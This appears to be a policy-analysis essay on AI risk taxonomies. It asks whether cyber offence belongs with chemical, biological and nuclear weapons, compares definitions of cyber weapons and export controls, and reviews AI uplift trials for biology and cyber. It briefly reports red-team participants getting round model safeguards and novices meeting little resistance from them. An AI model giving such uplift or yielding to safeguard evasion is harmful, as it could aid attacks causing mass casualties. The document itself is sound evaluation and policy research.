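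Chin gives CBRN risks and cyber offence the same value on six dimensions, and they differ only on entity. CBRN risks come from humans, while the entity for cyber offence is "variable" because an AI system could in theory carry out an entire attack without human involvement. Chin lists lethal autonomous weapons as similar to cyber offence, since either humans or AI systems could misuse them.

The matching ratings on seven dimensions are some evidence for a combined class, but the two risks could still differ in ways Chin doesn't rate. None of the dimensions covers how many people could carry out an attack, how much harm a typical one does, or whether the victims can recover. Chin notes that the harm from a cyberattack depends on its target, but the ratings don't reflect this. Some of the ratings are also hard to accept. Chin rates the reach of both risks as "internalized", meaning that the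 harm mostly stays with those directly involved, but the harm from a pandemic spreads well beyond them.

Chin's historical examples differ more than the ratings do. The CBRN example is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The cyber offence example is Stuxnet, malware that reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but is not known to have killed anyone.

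### How 272 experts ranked the combined class

The repository doesn't rate the severity of risks, so several of its creators asked experts to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains, each judging severity only for risks they said they knew about.

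For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the following five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-wide harm to democracy or privacy. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

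With no new efforts, cyberattacks and weapons scored 3.49 on average, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons at 21% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 28%), falling to 12% with pragmatic efforts. When all the experts, regardless of specialism, picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included cyberattacks and weapons, a larger share than for any other category.

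The ranking is more useful than the percentages. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and people who volunteer for such a study may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Even assuming pragmatic efforts, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, including the risk that AI systems work less well for some social groups. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

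Nobody can tell how much of the 21% comes from cyberattacks, which is also a problem that better forecasters could not fix. One expert may have imagined malware that costs the world economy $100 billion and kills no one, while another imagined an engineered pathogen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the class ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf AI tools. They did not divide it because more classes would have made an already long questionnaire unmanageable.

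The class also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, which is next to it at the top of the table and whose definition includes hacking and weapons design. Saeri and colleagues tried to separate the two by assigning a harm to cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. But they concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly go in both. An expert who fears AI hacking could therefore give both risks higher scores.

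Experts in the study gave developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, high responsibility for addressing nearly all 24 risks. Reclassifying the file-sharing exploit may therefore change what a developer does about it, but would rarely excuse the developer from acting.

### One class or several

Malicious intent is a good reason to have a domain for misuse, but it does not explain why that domain should have a combined class that puts malware with nerve agents instead of with fraud, where many computer criminals make their money. According to the sources, a human causes the harm on purpose in 75% of the risks in 4.2. The shares are similar in the neighbouring subdomains, at 77% for fraud and manipulation and 68% for disinformation and surveillance.

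That leaves mass harm as the main feature that distinguishes 4.2. A cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people, so emergency planners have reason to consider it alongside a chemical attack. Most cyberattacks are far less serious. A class based on mass harm ought to exclude minor attacks, such as one on a dentist's appointment book, but 4.2 sets no threshold that would exclude them.

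A more practical argument for grouping cyberattacks with other weapons is that they share some remedies. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so safeguards on the model can reduce many risks at once. The clearest example is protecting a model from theft, because a thief could use it for any of these purposes. But this argument also applies to disinformation, which has its own subdomain. Other remedies differ a great deal between weapons. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers, but there is no equivalent remedy for a nerve agent.

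The people involved also differ. Criminals attack computers every day for money, few people try to make biological weapons, and autonomous weapons mostly involve armies and their suppliers. The evidence differs as a result. Saeri and colleagues note that experts can base estimates of cybercrime on precedents. A catastrophic biological attack with AI's help has no precedent, so an average over the whole class mixes a risk that has a long record with one that experts have to imagine.

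Grouping cyberattacks with other weapons also makes testing harder. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* criticises most catalogues for never showing how to turn a named risk into a test with a graded result. It works through one risk, the leaking of personal data, and needs two scales even for that. A model gets the worst severity score if it reveals personal data from its training in 30% of trials, but the threshold is 60% for data that a user has just typed in, because that user has some idea of the exposure. If two kinds of privacy leak need separate scales, a single score for malware, pathogens and drones would mean very little.

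The combined class causes few problems in an index, where readers can find all the weapons in one place. It becomes misleading once someone attaches a probability, a test score or a rule to it. Listing cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomous weapons separately under the same heading would fix most of this, but would make the list longer. Some overlap would remain, because an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system, which Chin mentions, would belong under two of the three entries.

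## What counts as a cyber weapon

Writers on computer security disagree about whether malware is a weapon. The answer partly determines whether it belongs in a class with nerve agents and armed drones. Herr notes in *PrEP* that there is little agreement on what a weapon in cyberspace is, and blames vocabulary left over from the Cold War. AI taxonomies now use the term too, so the same disagreement affects them.

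### Five things people call a cyber weapon

Take a hotel whose door locks all take orders from one server.

- A vulnerability is a flaw. The server's login page has a programming mistake that lets strangers in. Nobody put it there to do harm, and it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.
- An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of the flaw. A security tester may write one only to convince the lock manufacturer that the flaw is real.
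- Malware is software that somebody designs to disrupt or damage a system or to get into it without permission, as Krzyzanowski (2025), in *Malware*, defines it. Here it might be a program that scrambles the room codes.
- An offensive cyber operation is something people do, sometimes through AI agents. A gang picks this hotel, gets into the server and locks two hundred guests out of their rooms until the owner pays. If a clerk sells the gang a password, the operation may need no exploit and no malware.
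- A model's ability to help with any of this is a property of the model and has no target. It would also let the manufacturer find the mistake first.

The manufacturer can make the exploit useless by fixing the flaw. Antivirus software may detect the malware, and the police may arrest the gang. None of these measures removes the model's ability, which only whoever controls the model can restrict.

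Taxonomies often don't distinguish between these five things. Gabriel and colleagues list finding vulnerabilities under offensive cyber operations, although finding a flaw is not itself an attack. The MIT repository's example of a cyber weapon is malware.

### Definitions by intent, parts and effects

The National Security Archive's *Cyber weapons* reproduces Thomas Rid's definition of a cyber weapon as computer code that somebody uses, or designs for use, to threaten or cause harm. The harm can be physical, functional or mental, and the victim can be a living being, a structure or a system. Code meant to stop a payroll system from working therefore qualifies. So does a harmless tool once somebody attacks with it, because the definition covers use as well as design.

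Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*, place cyber weapons on a spectrum from generic tools with little potential for harm to specific tools with a lot. They hypothesize, against much received wisdom at the time, that making a cyber weapon as destructive as possible takes far more money, intelligence and time, and probably also reduces the number of targets, the risk of collateral damage and the weapon's political usefulness.

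Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported in 2014 that a cyberattack on a German steel mill had sent heavy equipment out of control and severely damaged the plant. Analysts attributed the attack's success mainly to the attackers' intimate knowledge of how the mill worked, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015). Most of that knowledge would be useless against a different mill.

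Herr defines a cyber weapon as a combination of a propagation method that gets the code to its target, one or more exploits that take advantage of flaws there, and a payload that does what the attacker wants, such as stealing password files or deleting documents. The combination is a weapon only if its designer meant it to have destructive physical or digital effects. An analyst can often settle this by taking the program apart, without knowing who wrote it or why. An exploit on its own is only a component. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and erases everything has arguably not used a weapon, because the attack involved no exploit.

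*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* counts any application of information technology as a cyber weapon if it is designed to create specific negative effects on a target's systems or the information in them. It does not require destruction, so quietly changing the figures in a database would qualify.

The Tallinn Manual defines cyber weapons much more narrowly, because it is about war. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia to work out how international law applies to cyber operations. Its definition covers only means of cyber warfare used, designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. It depends on intended or actual consequences, and the same consequences make an operation an "attack" under the law of armed conflict.

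The hard part is deciding when software failure counts as damage to an object. Most of the experts thought that a loss of function counts if restoring it requires replacing physical components. Some would also have counted a loss that requires reinstalling the operating system. The majority thought that losing data alone does not damage an object.

Spying falls below the bar, but military lawyers find it hard to say what is only spying. *Easier Said than Done* (2014), an article on the legal side of cyber operations, calls the line between espionage and operations artificial. States have a longstanding habit of ignoring espionage in international law, so the label matters to them. It matters less to a bank whose money is disappearing. Access that lets an intruder read files will often let the intruder delete them too, and the victim cannot tell in advance which will happen. (The US Air Force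 seems to have sidestepped the question of names. Its 2011 instruction, which the article cites, covers legal reviews of "weapons and cyber capabilities".)

### The export controls on "intrusion software"

The nearest thing to an international list of cyber weapons comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control agreement. In 2013 its members added controls relating to "intrusion software". The definition roughly covers software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside, whether or not it causes harm.

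The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls cover systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Its *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* gives two reasons for the exclusion: every instance of intrusion software is different, and taking any infected device abroad might otherwise become an export violation.

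The same document lists these controls under surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools. The controls were meant to cover products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker sold to governments. Just Security doubted that the wording could cover FinFisher without also covering vulnerability information and ordinary automatic updaters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies* (2022) has a related entry for equipment that can search the traffic on a national-scale network and use it to map people's relationships. The entry exempts systems specially designed for marketing.

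In 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement the intrusion-software controls, and security companies and researchers strongly objected. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, vendors including Symantec and FireEye said the definition covered legitimate security products, because these also access a system and modify its code. The control on development technology would have covered proofs of concept, which are small exploits that demonstrate a flaw.

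In *BIS public comment* (2015), a submission to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, researchers also pointed out that they often report a flaw only to the client or the software's maker, so the exemption for published research would not cover their work. A researcher could therefore have needed a licence to warn a foreign company privately, but not to publish the flaw where criminals could read it.

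The department withdrew its proposal. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members amended the text so that cross-border sharing for vulnerability disclosure and incident response no longer requires a licence, according to Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised on the new wording, called the controlled technologies "cyberweapons" in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. CyberScoop reported that the White House cybersecurity coordinator also welcomed the change.

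The eventual US rule follows the amended text. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule requires a licence to export controlled items anywhere except Canada, unless an exception applies, but does not cover intrusion software itself. The disclosure exemption depends on why someone is sending the technology, much as trusted access depends on a user's purpose.

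### Seven cases under four definitions

Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the usual first example of a cyber weapon. NotPetya is a harder case. In June 2017 it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, made the data on their computers unreadable and interrupted shipping and drug manufacturing. A US estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data.

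The table applies the definitions to these two and to five more ordinary cases. The Wassenaar column shows what the export controls cover, which is not always the item in the first column.

| Case | Rid and McBurney | Herr | Tallinn Manual | Wassenaar controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tools for building or directing it |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Tools for building or directing it |
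| Ransomware | Yes | If it has all three parts | Usually not | Tools for building or directing it |
| Spyware sold to governments | Depends on the buyer's aim | No | No | Yes, the seller's delivery and control systems |
| Penetration-testing tool | Only if someone uses it to harm | No, without a destructive payload | Only if someone uses it to injure or destroy | Yes, if it generates or delivers intrusion software |
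| Published proof of concept | No | No | No | No, once it is public |
| Phishing email | No | No | No | No |

Whether NotPetya counts as a cyber weapon depends on what counts as damage. Many victims had to rebuild their computer systems. Some of the Tallinn experts would count having to reinstall an operating system as damage, while others would require that hardware be replaced. NotPetya is also hard to reconcile with Rid and McBurney's hypothesis, since it caused enormous economic damage while barely discriminating between targets. They could reply that it broke no machinery, and that a state looking for a usable weapon would not want one that also hits its allies.

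The two definitions that require destruction exclude spyware, while the Wassenaar controls were written to cover it. Under Rid's definition, which counts mental harm, spyware might be a weapon when a government uses it to frighten a journalist, but not when police use it to listen in on a kidnapper.

No definition of a cyber weapon includes the phishing email, which contains no code, although an attachment might. Yet phishing starts many serious attacks, and Gabriel and colleagues list it first among the cyber operations they describe. An operation can therefore be serious even if it uses no cyber weapon.

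### When the flaw is in the mathematics

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in the design of cryptographic algorithms, not just in the code that implements them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

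The HAWK attack is close to being an exploit, while the AES attack is closer to a mathematical result, and this difference matters when deciding whether to call either one a weapon. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A formal proof can help confirm it, but experts may still have to check that the proof establishes the right theorem.

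Different findings alarmed governments in December, and their details are secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. British officials confirmed that there was a discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

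Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They now intend to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

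Two days before the joint statement, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither side had publicly confirmed or denied this by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The joint statement does not mention a request.

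*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) then reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. It said that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the research. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the reports of a pause.

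The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts secrecy about particular findings but not a slowdown in looking for them. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. Nor can anyone assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and discloses this.)

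The disagreement is about how soon a rival would find the same weaknesses. If it would find them soon anyway, a pause mostly delays the defenders. If it is years behind, stolen research might let it catch up while everyone else is replacing their encryption. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's position, though both have models that few rivals can match.

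A mathematical result is not a weapon under any of the four definitions, because it isn't code, has no payload, and does no damage by itself. The controls on intrusion software don't cover it either, although the Wassenaar list has a separate entry for systems designed to defeat cryptography. A program that used the result to recover keys might qualify as a weapon if its user meant to do harm. Even then, it would mostly obtain other people's secrets, which the Tallinn Manual treats as espionage.

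A flaw in the mathematics behind the internet's encryption is better called a vulnerability than a weapon. Its remedy is unusual because no single company can repair it, so everyone has to switch to different mathematics. Switching won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted, and the NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. A government can have good reasons to keep such a flaw secret without calling it a weapon.

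### Are cyber weapons weapons like others?

UNIDIR's *Confronting cyberconflict*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes cyberconflict as simply conflict with the latest weapons to hand. The case for listing cyber weapons beside other weapons can build on this view as follows:

1. A weapon is a thing that people make or use to harm or threaten others.
2. Some people make and use code for this purpose.
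3. What a weapon is made of does not matter, only what it can do.
4. So some code is a weapon.
5. Weapons that can do comparable harm call for comparable treatment.
6. So cyber weapons belong with other weapons that can do comparable harm.

The first four steps of the argument are hard to reject. A saboteur can wreck a centrifuge with code or with explosives, and it would be strange to call only the explosives a weapon. The usual objections are stronger against the fifth step, because the same treatment may not work on two weapons that can do the same damage.

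The first objection people raise is that code is easy to copy. A missile is destroyed when it is used, but an attacker who uses malware keeps a copy and may give the victim one too. NotPetya used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. Customs officers cannot count copies, and inspectors have no factory to visit. But a copy is not always as destructive as the original attack. If Rid and McBurney are right, the most destructive code fits one target, so a stolen copy of Stuxnet would do little to an unrelated facility. The objection therefore applies best to generic tools. AI may also make the research needed to tailor an attack cheaper, which would weaken the part of their hypothesis about cost, but control systems would still differ from site to site.

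A patch can also make a cyber weapon useless. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, points out that such a weapon works only while the flaw it exploits still exists, which leaves a small window for using it. A routine update may therefore make some of a military's stockpiled exploits worthless. But many people install updates late or never. NotPetya spread about three months after Microsoft had released a patch for the leaked exploit it used. Because patches can make these weapons useless, defenders have a reason to look for flaws as fast as attackers do.

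Cyber attacks are rarely lethal, but some weapons, such as tear gas, aren't meant to be lethal either. The effects of a cyber attack are also often reversible. A company with good backups can restore its files, and a ransomware gang can undo its own attack once the victim pays. Some strategists consider reversibility an advantage, since a state can apply pressure and then remove it. But the centrifuges wrecked by Stuxnet could not be restored, and many of NotPetya's victims lost data permanently.

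The last objection, that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, is the strongest one against comparable treatment. A doctor can diagnose a wound without using a weapon, but a penetration tester often has to run a working exploit to find out whether a system is safe. The dispute over the 2015 export rule was about this problem, and governments settled it by exempting exchanges with a defensive purpose. Restricting exploits for everybody would leave open flaws that criminals might find anyway. Some cyber weapons may still deserve strict control, such as a finished program for wrecking one particular industrial plant, because they have few legitimate uses.

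### Which definition "develop cyber weapons" assumes

Someone can develop a weapon without using it, so the MIT repository's phrase "develop cyber weapons" needs a definition under which code can be a weapon before anyone uses it.

The definitions by intent, parts and effects all allow this because they take design into account, but most are too narrow for malware, the repository's own example. The Tallinn Manual would exclude most malware because it neither injures people nor breaks objects. Herr would exclude spyware and any program without an exploit, and the Wassenaar controls do not cover the malware itself. Rid's definition fits best because it requires only functional harm to a computer system, though it is still a little narrow, since some malware only monitors.

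Defining a cyber weapon by intent works well enough for a catalogue, which describes people who mean harm, but this definition is much harder to apply when someone asks for an exploit and their aim is unknown.

The other difficulty is how serious the harm must be for a program to count as a cyber weapon. A program that scrambles a hotel's room codes is a cyber weapon under Rid's definition, but the words "mass harm" in the title of the repository's class imply an effects test at least as strict as the Tallinn Manual's.

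## Chemical and biological uplift compared with cyber

An effects test measures how much damage a weapon can do. An AI developer also needs to know how much its model helps someone do that damage. Researchers estimate this by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with their other tools alone. They have measured it most thoroughly for biology.

### How researchers measure uplift

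An uplift study needs a baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group is allowed to use. This is usually the internet, which Anthropic used in its own trials because it was the most easily accessible alternative.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose 30% of novices who use a new model write a laboratory procedure that experts judge workable. Researchers could compare them with any of these groups:

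| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 3% | 30% | 27 points | 10 |
| The internet | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| The internet and last year's model | 28% | 30% | 2 points | 1.07 |

If 30% of novices succeed with a model's help, the uplift could be tenfold or almost zero, depending on how many succeed without it. Comparing each model only with the one before it also hides gradual change. If ten successive models each raise the novice success rate by two percentage points, no single comparison looks alarming, but the total increase is 20 points.

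Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses another model as its baseline. The company asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either its new model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to test what Beam's release adds to the risk. However, Reflection concluded from this small trial, whose results included a significant outlier, that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing two models cannot show that by itself, since both might be far more useful than the internet.

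In uplift tests, a control group meant to use only the internet may still get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the control group can use a chatbot at home after hours.

The participants' skill also matters, both because novices have more to learn and because experts are better at spotting a model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states may get less relative uplift because they already have strong capabilities, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. The company's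 assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

Researchers have to choose which step of the task to test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small for statistically significant results, distinguishes help with knowledge from help with carrying out a procedure. A model might greatly improve someone's written plan but barely improve their laboratory work.

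### From written plans to laboratory work

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first controlled tests, run at the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9.

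The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than the models did. An extra team of people skilled at getting round safeguards wrote the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues credit its biological part mainly to the team's diligent reading of academic papers. One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Walsh (2024) argued against treating this study or a similar one as conclusive, and the models tested in this study are now long out of date.

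Later studies of work done at a computer found much larger effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so the difference in success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model users would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if success was rare in both groups.

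*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

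The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet, either alone or with frontier models whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of those using the models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those using the internet alone.

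The models may still have helped. Model users progressed further through most of the steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or connect the tasks into one continuous project.

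One explanation is that a chatbot cannot teach manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had also given bad advice. They examined a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 model users who chose correctly, and 12 of them succeeded. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been 41% instead of 21%. This is only one task, and people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more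 uplift.

Trials have difficulty keeping up with new model releases. METR (2026), an AI evaluator that contributed a researcher to the laboratory trial, says the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

Even a large laboratory uplift would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because an attacker faces other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

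### Why CBRN threats come apart in practice

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans using either a search engine or an unreleased model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing ones.

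Only the radiological plans met this standard. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, but the chemical plans showed no material uplift. A model can give expert-level instructions without adding much to what its user could find by searching. A single average for CBRN could have hidden the radiological result, which led Amazon to add safeguards. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

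The comparison between domains is imperfect because the tasks differed. Participants in the nuclear scenario planned to acquire and smuggle material, with a budget ten times as large as in the other scenarios. Participants in every domain only wrote plans and did not carry them out.

The physical differences between these weapons are another reason to separate them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, but biological threats involve substances that are abundant in nature. The harm from a chemical weapon depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver, while a contagious pathogen can spread on its own. Anthropic puts chemical and biological evaluations in separate sections of its report on Claude Mythos Preview and lists uplift trials under biology.

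### Biology and cyber on seven dimensions

Biological and cyber misuse differ on almost every dimension that matters for preventing or responding to an attack:

| Dimension | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case severity | Millions of deaths | Long, widespread loss of essential services |
| Frequency of real attacks | Very rare | Constant |
| Physical bottlenecks | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Few, except when the target is industrial equipment |
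| Speed of feedback to the attacker | Usually slow | Often immediate |
| Benefit to defenders of the same knowledge | Large, but slow to arrive | Direct |
| Speed of repair | Months or years | Hours to months |
| Ease of attribution | Hard | Hard, though accusations may come sooner |

Nobody has deliberately caused a pandemic, so the evidence for the worst biological case comes from outbreaks that nobody is known to have planned. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The worst cyberattacks have mostly cost money. NotPetya did about a tenth of the financial damage that counted as catastrophic in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but no cyberattack has come close to the survey's threshold of a million deaths. The case for including cyber in a mass-harm class is therefore much stronger if financial losses count.

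Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. By comparison, the FBI received more than 2,800 complaints about ransomware in 2023 alone. People do try to use AI for risky biology. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases in which researchers sought its models' help with work that had potential dual-use implications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats these cases as evidence of real misuse attempts that the company disrupted. But Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart, so these cases are not equivalent to ransomware attacks.

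Most participants in the laboratory trial failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which shows how much the physical work slows a biological attacker. Trained scientists face a similar problem. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. A computer intruder usually needs only a computer and a connection, though the attackers who damaged the German steel mill also needed detailed knowledge of the plant.

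Cyber attackers also learn faster from their mistakes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts computer programs, which researchers can often check immediately at negligible cost, with biomedical experiments, which are slow, costly and only partly informative. An attacker can likewise run an exploit on a copy of the target's software, see it fail and try again. This advantage shrinks when the target is a power station whose equipment the attacker cannot copy. Fast feedback also helps evaluators, who can watch a model break into a test system. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that the threshold for dangerous ability was better defined in cyber than it is in biology, where policymakers may not agree on what counts as dangerous.

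Defenders can use the same knowledge as attackers most directly in cyber, since the person who finds a flaw can often help fix it. This is one reason to give some defenders access to models' riskier abilities. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards on a version of its Mythos 5 model for a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Knowledge of pathogens also helps people develop vaccines, but Mouton and colleagues estimate that developing a complex vaccine costs more than $1 billion, while a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000.

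Repair is also usually faster in cyber. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although users may take a long time to install the fix, as NotPetya's victims did. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and billions of people then needed doses.

Attacks are hard to attribute in both fields. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its sole suspect, who had died before any trial. Investigators may not recognise a biological attack as deliberate. When members of a religious group made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984, health officials at first blamed poor hygiene. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia's military for the NotPetya cyberattack within eight months, but it is easier to name a government than to try its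 hackers.

### Can a cyberattack cause mass harm?

The argument for including cyber in a mass-harm class starts from how much people depend on computers to stay alive. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital later said a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

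A longer power cut would be far more dangerous, because water pumps need electricity and hospital generators eventually run out of fuel. Damage from cyber attacks can usually be repaired quickly, but Stuxnet showed that code can destroy machinery, and replacing a large electrical transformer can take more than a year. If an attack destroyed enough transformers, restoring the computers would not bring the power back.

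The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) observes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. That is a reason to plan for all three kinds of attack, but it does not mean they are equally likely or deadly.

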